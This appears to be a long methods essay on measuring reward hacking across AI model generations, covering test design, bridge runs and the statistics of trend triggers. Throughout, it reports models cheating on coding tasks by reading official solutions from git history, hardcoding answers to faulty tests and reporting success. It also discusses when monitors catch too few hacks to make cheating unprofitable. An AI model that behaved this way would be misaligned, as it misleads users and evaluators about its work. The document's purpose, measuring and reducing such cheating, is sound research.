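The rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 is 24, 42 or 49 points, depending on the denominator. Only the last two would trigger a doubling rule. The audit's figure is the largest because it leaves out 17 tasks that Opus 4.7 passed and Fable 5 failed. Opus 4.7 cheated on 10 of those tasks, so leaving them out lowers its cheating rate.

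A trend trigger should normally divide by all tasks tested, because that total stays the same however many tasks each model passes. The judges would then have to read failed runs too. Scale AI's judges did not, so the first row counts failed attempts to cheat as runs without hacking. This omission could be serious, because in 2025 METR found much more hacking once it read every run in the affected task families.

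A model can also have a low cheating rate because it does very little work. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models data-analysis tasks containing a planted shortcut that raised the visible score but failed on hidden data. Kimi K2.5, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had the lowest rate of the seven, cheating in 20.8% of all runs. But it logged no experiments in more than half of its runs, and it cheated in 46.8% of the runs where it logged at least one. If the next version of Kimi logged experiments in every run and still cheated in 46.8% of them, its overall rate would more than double.

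### Access to the answers

The newer models may have cheated less on SWE-bench Pro because they had fewer opportunities. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better alignment, meaning less willingness to cheat. Software projects record their changes in a system called git, and if a test environment includes changes made after the task was set, a model can look up the official solution. With internet access, it may also find the solution on the project's public page. Scale AI used existing runs and did not equalize access to either source.

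Unauthorized use of hidden answers, typically from git history, fell more than any other kind of cheating across the five tests. It fell from 33 cases for Fable 5 to 7 for Fable 5.1, and from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 for GPT-6 Astra. It was also the kind of cheating that depended most on what the models could access. The newer models may have been less inclined to look for answers, or there may have been fewer answers to find.

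An experiment at Cursor shows how much a model's access to information can matter. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* compares the same models on SWE-bench Pro before and after removing the git history and restricting internet access. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. These scores don't directly measure rates of cheating, and some of the loss may come from blocking legitimate uses of the internet. Even so, the results suggest that the restricted test would hide most of the rise in cheating between the two models that the open test would reveal. Cursor has an interest in such comparisons because it sells its own coding model, Composer 2.5, but it reported that Composer lost the most, 20.7 points.

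Two testers can both use SWE-bench Pro and still give models different access to the answers. Cursor blocked all network traffic except to approved sources of software packages. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a narrower method that moves the git history to a hidden folder and blocks GitHub, which hosts many of the projects. A model might still find a copy of the answer on another website. The center also warns that the official packaged version of the test may still have the original loopholes. A commitment therefore has to name the test, its version and the network settings.

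### Instructions, effort, harnesses and judges

Many models let users choose how much the model reasons before it answers. Jain compared several of these settings on a related test, SWE-bench Multilingual, and used the drop in score under restricted access as a rough measure of cheating. At maximum effort, the score dropped 4.3 points for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 points for Opus 4.8. At the "high" setting, two steps below the maximum, it dropped only 3.8 points for Opus 4.8. A developer that compared Opus 4.7 at maximum effort with Opus 4.8 at "high" would have seen a slight improvement.

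Instructions can change which of two models cheats more. Prasad and colleagues ran half of their tests with an added rule against relying on leaked or duplicated data. With the rule, GPT-5.4's cheating rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Jain also saw more hacking attempts when the instructions told models to keep working without stopping.

The measured fall in reward hacking between generations can also depend on the instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes "impossible tasks", which are programming tasks that a model cannot complete honestly because of a hidden fault, such as a bug in one of the tests. When models were given only the task, the rate of reward hacking was 78% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 51% for Opus 4, a fall of about a third. When they were also told not to hardcode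 answers and to report faulty tests, the rates were 80% and 19%, a fall of about three-quarters. The second fall was larger because Opus 4 followed the extra instructions far better than Sonnet 3.7 did.

In May 2025, Anthropic gave the rate with the extra instructions as 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4. That September it corrected the figures to 19% and 7%, which reversed the order of the two models, but it left a caption saying that Opus 4 had done better. It had already published the correct figures in August, in a document about the next model, so two sets were in circulation for four weeks. A later Opus model that scored 10% would have appeared to double Opus 4's rate under the original figure and to nearly halve it under the corrected one. A developer that corrects a figure should therefore recalculate every trigger that used it.

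The effect of the harness is less clear. Prasad and colleagues moved two models from their makers' own harnesses to a shared one. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 71.1% to 67.0%, but each model had about 100 matched runs, so both changes could have been due to chance.

Changing the judge model made little difference to Prasad and colleagues' overall result. Their two original judges gave an average cheating rate of 57.1%, and a third judge from an unrelated company gave 59.5% when it relabeled all 1,258 runs. The original judges disagreed much more on tasks where the data contained no real pattern and the honest response was to say so. One found cheating in 11.7% of those runs and the other in 21.0%. A developer that switched from the first judge to the second would have come close to triggering a rule based on the cheating rate doubling on those tasks,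 even though the model hadn't changed.

Testers also have to decide how to treat runs in which they have identified cheating. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave about 11 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the cheating runs gave 71 hours, but with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours, partly because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability. A time horizon measures capability, but any trigger that depends on a score has the same problem. If a developer counted cheating as failure for one model and as success for the next, it could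 report a huge jump in capability even if both models behaved identically.

### A frozen core and equal access

The simplest remedy is to keep some tasks unchanged. A developer could test every new model on the same 500 tasks, with the same instructions, software versions, effort setting and number of attempts. The trend trigger would use only these tasks. Newer tasks would have a separate rate, which could count toward the trigger once at least two models had attempted them.

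The developer should choose the core before seeing how any model behaves on it, since a test built around an old model's behavior tends to make the next model look better than it is. For one of its other tests of the Claude 4 models, Anthropic selected programming problems on which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had shown some tendency to cheat. That is a sensible way to check whether a known fault has gone away, but it would bias a measurement of the trend between models.

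A frozen core also gets less useful over time, because answers may leak into training data and the tasks may become too easy for newer models. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, varied the difficulty of three puzzles, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle, and found that most models cheated more as the puzzles got harder. A developer will eventually have to replace some of the core. It could replace a fifth of the tasks at a time and test at least one model on both the old tasks and their replacements.

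Equal access means every model gets the same files, network settings and harness. The developer has to check this by running models in the environment, since written settings may have no effect. In one SWE-bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues found that the harness never used a setting that revealed the location of the official solution, so editing it would have changed nothing. In another task, they blocked the route to the answer through git but left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere. The original cheat no longer worked, so the repair looked successful, but a model found the copy in one of seven new attempts.

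After a developer closes a hole like this, it has to retest the old model to compare it fairly with the new one.

### Linking tests and the 1986 reading results

Education researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, using methods called linking to compare results from different versions of a test. One method is to put some of the same questions in both versions, as a frozen core does. Another is to give the two versions to random groups of similar pupils, so that any difference in average results must come from the test.

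The classic warning comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tracks what American schoolchildren know. Its 1986 results seemed to show that reading among 9- and 17-year-olds had become much worse in two years. Researchers doubted the drop because a country's reading ability normally changes slowly. Many of the questions were the same as in 1984, but the testers had reordered them and put them in booklets with different subjects.

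In 1988 the testers gave the 1984 arrangement to one random group of pupils and the 1986 arrangement to another. The second group did worse, and the difference accounted for much of the apparent decline. Albert Beaton, one of the investigators, concluded, "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

A model normally starts each run with no memory of the last one, so a developer can give the same model both the old and new versions of a test. Pupils who take both versions may do better on the second because of practice, which is one reason for using separate groups. Running an old model on the new test, or a new model on the old test, is called a bridge run. The developer has to keep the old model available, and outside testers need continued access to it too.

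### A bridge run with invented numbers

Suppose a developer tests model A on 500 tasks and finds cheating in 40 runs, or 8%. Before releasing model B, it replaces some of the tasks with harder ones and updates the harness. Model B cheats in 90 of 500 runs on the new test, or 18%. The rate has more than doubled, so it would trigger a commitment that applies when the rate doubles.

The developer then runs A on the new test and B on the old one, which gives the following results.

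| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 of 500 (8%) | 75 of 500 (15%) |
| Model B | 50 of 500 (10%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

Model A's rate is 7 points higher on the new test, although A has not changed. So the test accounts for 7 of the 10 points in the apparent rise, and the difference between the models accounts for the other 3. B's rate is 1.2 times A's on the new test and 1.25 times A's on the old one, so the doubling rule should not fire on either test.

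A bridge run can also reveal a rise. Suppose the new test instead removes the git history, and A cheats on 2% of its tasks while B cheats on 6%. The rate has tripled, so the rule should fire. Without the bridge run, the only figure to compare with B's 6% would be A's 8% on the old test, and B would look like an improvement.

The two tests may disagree. If B had cheated on 20% of the old tasks instead of 10%, its rate would be 2.5 times A's on the old test and still only 1.2 times A's on the new one. No single conversion factor could link the tests, because changing the test affected the two models differently. This worry is realistic, since Prasad and colleagues' extra rule lowered GPT-5.4's rate and raised DeepSeek's. The cautious response is to treat the trigger as met if either comparison meets it, because B is much more likely than A to cheat in at least one setting. Running several old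 models on the new test would show how common such differences are.

Bridge runs would also largely settle the question Scale AI left open, which is whether reduced access explains the fall in cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. A tester could run Astra with exactly the access Sol had when it cheated on 71 of 104 tasks. If Astra still did not cheat, reduced access could not explain the fall. The tester could also run Sol with Astra's access. If Sol's rate then dropped to nearly zero, the difference in access would be enough to explain the published fall, although Astra might still be less inclined to cheat.

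A developer that releases a model every six weeks would make eight or nine comparisons a year. If it changed the test each time and linked each version only to the previous one, small errors could add up. Keeping one older model as a permanent anchor and running it on every new version of the test would help reveal this drift. In this example, that would require 500 extra runs per model for each new version of the test.

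### Judging old transcripts again

If only the judge model has changed, the developer doesn't need to run the old model again. It can give the old model's saved transcripts to the new judge and use the resulting rate as the reference. Suppose the old judge flagged cheating in 8% of model A's runs and the new judge flags it in 12% of the same runs. The developer should then compare model B's rate under the new judge with 12%, not 8%.

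The developer should do this separately for each type of task, since an overall match can hide a large disagreement like the one over Prasad and colleagues' patternless data. The developer also needs people to label a sample of the transcripts, because two judge models can agree and both be wrong. That sample should include borderline cases, where Scale AI's two human labelers differed.

The old transcripts have to contain the same information as the new ones. If the developer saved the new model's private reasoning but not the old model's, the judge would have more evidence of deliberate cheating by the new model. The developer could remove the reasoning from the new transcripts before comparing the models. It should also keep the files each model produced and the commands it ran, because a later judge may need them to recognize a kind of cheating nobody was looking for at the time.

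### Rates per exploitable opportunity

Many tasks offer no practical way to cheat, so the overall cheating rate depends on how many tasks in the test do offer one. A developer can correct for this by dividing the number of runs in which the model cheated by the number in which it had a usable opportunity.

Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks, 100 of which contain a shortcut, and a model takes the shortcut in 50. Its overall rate is 5%, and its rate per opportunity is 50%. The developer then repairs 60 of the faulty tasks. If the next model takes 20 of the remaining 40 shortcuts, the overall rate falls to 2% but the rate per opportunity is still 50%. The overall rate fell because the test contains fewer shortcuts, and the new model is as likely as the old one to cheat when it can.

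Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in an ordinary test. Newer models in the Scale AI audit often cheated on tasks that older ones had passed without cheating. If the developer counts only the shortcuts that a model has already used, the denominator of the reward hacking rate will grow as models get better at finding them.

Planting shortcuts in a test lets researchers know in advance how many opportunities a model has to take them, at least for the planted ones. Every run in Prasad and colleagues' test contains one. Roth and colleagues also remove the need for a judge model. They add a small file system to text games and hide an answer or a faulty piece of game code in it. Software records whether the model opens the answer file or exploits the fault, so the same action always gets the same label, whichever model performs it.

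Automatic detection has its own problems. The software counts opening the answer file as a hack even if the model never used the answer. It also misses any way of cheating that its designers did not plan for. Roth and colleagues count a series of three games as a hack if the model cheats in any of them, so a developer that switched to series of ten games would probably see a higher rate. Planted shortcuts may also be easier to find, or more obviously part of a test, than the accidental ones that models come across in real work.

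Rates per opportunity also vary with the type of opportunity. In Roth and colleagues' games, GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden answers but exploited faulty code in 28% of its series. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast opened the answers in 56% and exploited the code in 32%. GPT-5.4's overall rate would be 14% on a test with equal numbers of the two opportunities, and 21% on one with three times as many code faults as hidden answers. A developer therefore has to keep the mix of shortcuts fixed as well as their number, or publish a separate rate for each type.

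## Deciding whether a measured rise is real

The measured rate can change by chance even if a developer keeps the tasks, the harness and the judge model the same, because a model may cheat on a task in one run and solve it honestly in the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analyzing language model tests, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

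Suppose two models both cheat on 3% of tasks, and each attempts 67 tasks. A rule that fires whenever the measured rate at least doubles from the first model to the second would fire about 32% of the time, counting any rise from zero as a doubling. A trend trigger therefore has to account for how large a rise could occur by chance.

### The range around one rate

In Terminal-Bench, one of the five tests in Scale AI's audit, a model works by typing commands into a terminal. Luo and colleagues report that the cheating rate on this test tripled from 1.49% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 4.48% for Claude Opus 5, and they count this among several signs that newer releases cheated more. These rates correspond to 1 task and 3 tasks out of 67.

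A 95% interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. Luo and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which works well for small counts. For a measured rate p from n tasks, its two ends are

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Opus 5, p is 0.0448 and n is 67, so the interval runs from 1.5% to 12.4%.

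| Model | Tasks with cheating | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 67 | 1.5% | 0.3% to 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 of 67 | 4.5% | 1.5% to 12.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 67 | 1.5% | 0.3% to 8.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 of 67 | 3.0% | 0.8% to 10.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 of 78 | 1.3% | 0.2% to 6.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 of 78 | 12.8% | 7.1% to 22.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 68 | 0% | 0% to 5.3% |

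The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable at counts this low. It would put Opus 5's rate between −0.5% and 9.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's at exactly zero with no uncertainty. Under the Wilson formula, a model that cheats on none of n tasks could still have a true rate of up to z²/(n + z²), which is 5.3% for 68 tasks. A developer would need 381 tasks without any cheating to bring that limit below 1%.

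### The difference between two rates

Two intervals can overlap even when chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the rates. It is better to calculate an interval for the difference itself. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard method. For models A and B, the interval is

(pB − pA) ± 1.96 √( pA(1 − pA)/nA + pB(1 − pB)/nB )

The square root is the standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves that difference. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the rate changed by 3.0 ± 5.7 points. The true change could be anything from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 8.7, so these figures are no evidence of a rise. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate changed by 11.5 ± 7.8 points. This range excludes zero, so it is fairly good evidence of a rise.

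The Opus result also depends on which tasks the comparison includes. Across all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, Luo and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 cheated on 3 and Opus 5 on 4, so the tripling nearly disappears. OpenAI's rise is still large across the full set, from 1 task to 11.

### When both models attempt the same tasks

To see which of two models cheats more, testers can look only at the tasks where one cheated and the other didn't, because tasks where both or neither cheated don't help to show which. The audit's counts for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5 on 49 SWE-bench Pro tasks are as follows.

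| | Fable 5 cheated | Fable 5 did not cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 cheated | 11 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 did not cheat | 25 | 12 |

Only Fable 5 cheated on 25 tasks, and only Opus 4.7 cheated on 1. If the two models were equally prone to cheating, each of these 26 tasks would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 26) ÷ 2²⁶ = 54 ÷ 67,108,864 ≈ 0.0000008

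There is 1 way for Fable 5 alone to have cheated on all 26 tasks, and there are 26 ways for it alone to have cheated on all but one. The 2 in front counts the same splits with Opus 4.7 as the model that cheated more. In general, if one model alone cheated on b tasks and the other alone cheated on a larger number c, the tester adds up the ways to choose 0, 1, 2 and so on up to b tasks out of b + c, doubles the total and divides by 2^(b + c).

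This calculation is called McNemar's exact test, and its result is a p-value. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as Fable 5's about once in 1.2 million comparisons. The split between OpenAI's models on SWE-bench Pro was even more uneven, with 1 task on which only GPT-5.1 Codex cheated and 70 on which only GPT-5.6 Sol did.

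If failed attempts count as honest, the audit's totals imply that, of the 70 tasks both models attempted, Fable 5 alone cheated on 28 and Opus 4.7 alone cheated on 11. The p-value is then about 0.0095, which is still significant but more than 10,000 times larger than before. A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a difference in the models' access to the answers.

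Pairing also narrows the interval for the difference if the models tend to cheat on the same tasks. For Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, it reduces the margin of error from about 17 points to 15. The reduction is usually smaller when both models rarely cheat, because there are then few tasks on which both cheat.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine newer models with their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. Misbehavior fell in five pairs and rose in four, which suggests no general trend. The paper bases its main claim about change over time on only two of those four rises, in the Grok and GPT families.

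### How many attempts a trigger needs

Before testing a model, a developer should work out how large a rise the test could detect. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a rise of a given size. For 80% power, with a 5% chance of a false result when nothing has changed, the number of attempts each model needs is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB) ) ÷ (pB − pA)²

The 1.96 sets the rate of false results, counting both false rises and false falls, and the 0.84 sets the power. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 attempts per model.

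| True rise | Attempts needed per model |
|---|---|
| 0.2% to 0.6% | 3,900 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,320 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 |

A core of 500 tasks would detect a rise from 2% to 4% only 46% of the time. With 67 tasks and a starting rate of 1.5%, the newer model would have to cheat on roughly 14% of tasks for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Miller suggests new tests should have at least 1,000 questions.

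All these figures assume independent attempts. Repeated attempts at the same task provide less information, because they share whatever is unusual about that task. Suppose one task in ten has a loophole, and a model exploits it in 40% of attempts at those tasks, for an overall rate of 4%. If a developer picks 100 tasks and 15 happen to have loopholes instead of 10, the measured rate will be about 6%, and more attempts at the same tasks won't correct the error.

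Miller gives the variance of the rate, which is the square of its standard error, as

( V + W/K ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of tasks and K the number of attempts at each. V is the variance between tasks in the chance of cheating, and W is the average variance between attempts at one task. More attempts at each task shrink only the term containing W. In the loophole example V is 0.0144 and W is 0.024, so ten attempts at each of 100 tasks give the same precision as about 229 attempts at different tasks. Unlimited attempts at the same 100 tasks would only raise that to about 267. Repeats would count in full if the commitment concerned only those 100 tasks, but the result would then be much weaker evidence of the model's behavior elsewhere.

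Related questions cause the same problem. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times larger, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) treats six rewordings of one question as a single unit for this reason. Kaplan also checks the method by comparing each version of a model with itself. On one set of questions, 2 of 40 versions appeared to differ significantly from themselves, the number expected at a 5% false-positive rate.

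A developer could run this check on its reference model before relying on a trend trigger. If the test too often shows a difference between the model and itself, there is a source of noise that the formulas leave out. For example, Kaplan found that an unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

### Watching many behaviors at once

A developer that tracks more behaviors will get more false alarms. If it tracks 20 independent behaviors, each with a 5% chance of falsely showing a change, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. About half of these false changes will be falls, but a trigger that responds only to rises would still misfire for about 40% of releases in which nothing had changed.

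The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of behaviors. Each of the 20 then needs a p-value of 0.0025 or lower, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. But the correction makes real rises harder to detect. With 1,140 attempts per model, the chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% drops from 80% to 41%. Restoring it to 80% would take about 2,170 attempts per model.

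The Scale AI audit shows how much the correction can matter. It covers ten series of models, one for each developer on each test, which together contain 19 steps from one model to the next. Dividing 5% by 19 gives a p-value limit of 0.0026. The rise from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 easily passes on their 49 shared tasks but fails over all 70 tasks. The Terminal-Bench rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol also fails, with a paired p-value of about 0.004 if GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on the one task where GPT-5.5 did, and 0.012 if it didn't.

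A developer may need fewer tasks if it tests all 20 behaviors at the ordinary 5% level, then uses new tasks to retest only the few that seem to have become more common. If the trigger fires only when both tests show a significant rise, the chance of a false alarm across all 20 behaviors is about 1%. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting a rise, both will detect it 64% of the time.

### Rules that use several generations

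The possible rules give different results for the slow climb described earlier, from 2.0% to 4.1% over five models. The table below assumes 1,140 independent attempts per model. Its middle columns give the chance of finding a significant rise when a model is compared with the previous model or with the first.

| Model | True rate | Compared with previous model | Compared with first model | Cumulative sum |
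|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | | | 0 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.9% | 11% | 28% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 3.5% | 13% | 59% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 4.1% | 11% | 83% | 3.0 |

A rule that compares each model only with its predecessor would probably miss a rise that happens in small steps. Medical regulators call a similar problem "bio-creep", in which a series of approved changes gradually makes a product worse. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated updates to medical software and found that bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that did not limit the rate of wrong approvals.

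Comparing each model with a fixed reference model detects a slow climb, but it can miss a rise that follows an improvement. If the reference model cheated on 24% of tasks and a later one on 3%, the rate could climb back to 20% without triggering the commitment. Using the best earlier model as the reference would fix this but create false alarms, because the lowest of several measured rates is usually low partly by luck. If five models all have a true rate of 4% and each makes 500 attempts, the lowest measured rate will average about 3%. A sixth model with the same true rate will then typically measure about one percentage point higher than the lowest of the five.

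A cumulative sum adds up small rises until they are large enough to matter. The developer chooses an allowance above the starting rate, such as half a point above 2%. For each new model, it updates the total as follows:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + rate − 2.5)

If the rule fires when the total reaches 1 point, it fires for the fourth model in the table. Real measurements would add noise to these totals, and the starting rate would also be uncertain.

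*SafeDream* (2026), which uses a cumulative sum to detect attempts to manipulate a chatbot, calls the method "provably optimal" for finding a change quickly at a given false-alarm rate. The proof applies to a sudden and lasting change in a long stream of readings, but a developer may have only eight or nine releases a year. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), which uses the same method to monitor companies that run AI models, says the detection delay is inversely proportional to the square of the change's size. If a 4-point rise took two releases to detect, a 2-point rise would take about eight, or nearly a year at six weeks per release.

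A developer could also fit a straight line through the rates and use its slope as the trigger. This is rarely reliable with three or four models. If three models differ only by chance, their rates will come out in rising order one time in six. With four models this happens one time in 24, so even an unbroken rise barely meets the 5% significance standard.

The usual test of a slope estimates the noise from how far the points lie from the line, and three points are too few to estimate it well. The slope would have to be 12.7 times its standard error to be significant at the 5% level, or 4.3 times with four points. Rates of 2%, 4% and 5% in successive generations lie close to a straight line, but their slope has a p-value of 0.12.

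The slope of a line fitted to three evenly spaced models also doesn't depend on the middle model's rate. Opus 4.7, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 cheated on 24%, 73% and 11% of their tasks, so the fitted line falls by 6.5 points per release. A rule based on slope would have counted this series as steady improvement despite Fable 5's high rate.

For most developers, the best choice is to compare each model with both its predecessor and a fixed reference model. These are two tests, so the developer has to divide the permitted false alarms between them.

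### Proof of a rise or proof of no rise

A stricter test gives fewer false alarms but misses more real rises. The next table shows the trade-off with 1,140 attempts per model.

| Chance of a false rise when nothing has changed | Chance of missing a rise from 2% to 4% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 2.5% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 41% |

At a 10% false-alarm rate, a developer with nine releases a year would get about one false alarm a year for each behavior. That is probably acceptable if the response is to read some transcripts, but not if it is to cancel a release.

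The developer also has to decide whether inconclusive evidence should trigger the commitment. Let d be the measured rise, s its standard error and m the largest rise the developer will tolerate. A rule that requires evidence that the rise exceeds m fires only if d − 1.645s is above m. A rule that requires the developer to show that the rise is below m fires unless d + 1.645s is below m. The multiplier is 1.645 because each rule is a one-sided test at the 5% level.

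For Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench, d is 3.0 points and s is 2.9. With a tolerance of 2 points, a rule that fires only on proof of a rise doesn't fire, because the lower limit is −1.8, but a rule that fires unless a rise is ruled out does, because the upper limit is 7.8. The second rule would have fired even if both models had cheated on exactly 3 tasks, since 67 tasks are too few to rule out a 2-point rise.

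*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) examines the same choice for model upgrades that might damage some capability. In one calculation, an upgrade does four times the tolerated damage, but the test is noisy. A developer that blocks upgrades only on proof of harm would release it 56% of the time, while one that requires proof that any harm is within the tolerated level would release it less than 0.1% of the time.

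Zhang and colleagues also simulated an upgrade that damaged one of 32 capabilities slightly more than allowed. A policy of blocking upgrades only on proof of harm released it in 99.7% of trials, while a policy that required proof of safety released it in 2.6%. The first rate was so high partly because the policy corrected for testing 32 capabilities, which made harm harder to prove. Requiring proof of safety on every capability needs no such correction, because a harmful upgrade is released only if it passes the test for the capability it damaged.

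The main argument for requiring developers to prove that the rate has not risen is that it gives them a reason to test thoroughly. If the trigger fires only on proof of a rise, a developer can avoid it by running a small, noisy test.

The drawback is that clearing a model that hasn't got worse can take many attempts. If both models cheat on 2% of tasks, a developer needs about 610 attempts per model for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 2 percentage points, and about 2,420 to rule out a rise of 1 point. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with small networks that read handwritten digits. Their rule rejected every proposed upgrade, including some with better average accuracy, because they had only 35 to 37 test examples per digit.

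A reasonable compromise is for the developer to investigate unless the test rules out an unacceptable rise, and to restrict or delay the model once the test shows one. The developer should also commit to a minimum number of attempts, so that it can't avoid a restriction or delay by testing too little. When a test finds no rise, the developer can follow Kaplan's practice of reporting how large a change the test could have missed.

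Neither rule works if the developer can keep testing candidate models until one passes. Zhang and colleagues simulated a developer testing 100 candidates, all slightly too harmful to release, with a 5% chance of wrongly passing each one. At least one candidate passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% among the candidates cut this to 3.0%. The developer should either make that correction or choose one candidate before running the test that decides whether the trigger fires.

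## Reported declines in reward hacking after targeted fixes

A targeted fix is a change to training or to a test environment that aims at one known misbehavior. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported large falls in cheating or deception after such fixes. These fixes are examples of what a developer could do once a trend trigger fires. But most of the reports come from the company that made the fix, designed the test, and chose the earlier model for comparison.

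### From Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude 4

Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated noticeably more on programming tasks than the preceding version of Claude Sonnet 3.5. Anthropic responded by building tests for the behavior and running them throughout the training of its next models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, to catch it early. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 hardcoded answers 67% less than Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4 69% less. The published rates start with Sonnet 3.7, so they don't include the earlier increase that prompted the tests.

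| Measurement (May 2025) | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected coding tasks, cheating flagged by a classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| Selected coding tasks, solution fails hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks, no extra instructions | 78% | 47% | 45% |
| Impossible tasks, told not to hardcode | 80% | 5% | 10% |
| First training environment | 54% | 15% | 13% |
| Second training environment | 4% | 2% | 2% |
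| Average of the six | 47.2% | 15.2% | 14.3% |

The averages in the last row fell by 68% and 70%, close to the published figures. These falls depend most on the tests with the highest rates, and the impossible tasks account for more than half of Sonnet 3.7's total. Anthropic later corrected its figures for those tasks. With Opus 4's corrected rates of 51% and 19%, its average falls by 61%.

The first two rows use different measures on the same kind of task. A classifier (a program that labels text) judged Sonnet 4 to have cheated 91% less often than Sonnet 3.7. When Anthropic ran the models' solutions through tests the models had not seen, the failure rate fell by only 48%. Under the classifier's measure, Anthropic would have met a promise to halve the rate of cheating, but under the unseen tests it would have narrowly missed.

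In one of the impossible tasks, the user asks for a function that calculates integrals and supplies a test with a wrong expected answer, 0.152621 instead of about 0.8427. Sonnet 3.7 wrote the expected answers into its function, even when the user had told it not to, and reported success. Opus 4 also added a special case for the faulty test when the user hadn't forbidden it, but it told the user that the expected value looked wrong. When given the instruction, it left the test failing and explained the error.

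Opus 4's uninstructed answer is better for the user than Sonnet 3.7's because the user can at least see the problem. But both models wrote a special case to pass the test, so both answers count equally in a simple tally of hacks. A developer that wants to reward disclosure has to count hidden and admitted hacks separately.

### How the fixes work

The most direct fix is to repair the training environment so the hack no longer earns a reward. If a task rewards a model for passing three visible tests, the developer can add hidden tests that a hardcoded answer will fail. Anthropic removed weaknesses of this sort before releasing Claude 4 and made its rewards harder to exploit. It also rewrote some instructions to match what the environment rewarded, since a model told to write general code but rewarded only for passing tests gets conflicting messages.

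A developer can also penalize hacks during training by using a classifier or judge model to check each attempt and lower the score of any that cheated. This depends on good detection. For Claude 4, Anthropic kept revising its classifiers as it found new kinds of gaming, and it trained human reviewers to spot hacks in its coding environments. In its published account, Anthropic describes this as monitoring and does not say how much of it fed directly into the models' rewards.

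Training on honest failure gives the model something better to do when it cannot succeed. The developer includes tasks that are impossible or too hard, and rewards the model for saying so. A simple calculation shows why this can help. Suppose that on an impossible task a successful hack earns 1 point, a hack that the monitor catches loses 1 point, and an honest admission of failure earns nothing. If the monitor catches a share c of hacks, the average reward for hacking is

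(1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c

Hacking has a higher expected reward than honesty unless the monitor catches at least half of the hacks. If the developer gives half a point for an honest admission, hacking has the higher expected reward only when 1 − 2c is more than 0.5, where c is the fraction of hacks caught, so the monitor needs to catch only a quarter. The developer can't keep raising the reward for admissions, because the closer it gets to a full point, the less the model gains by solving a task that turns out to be possible.

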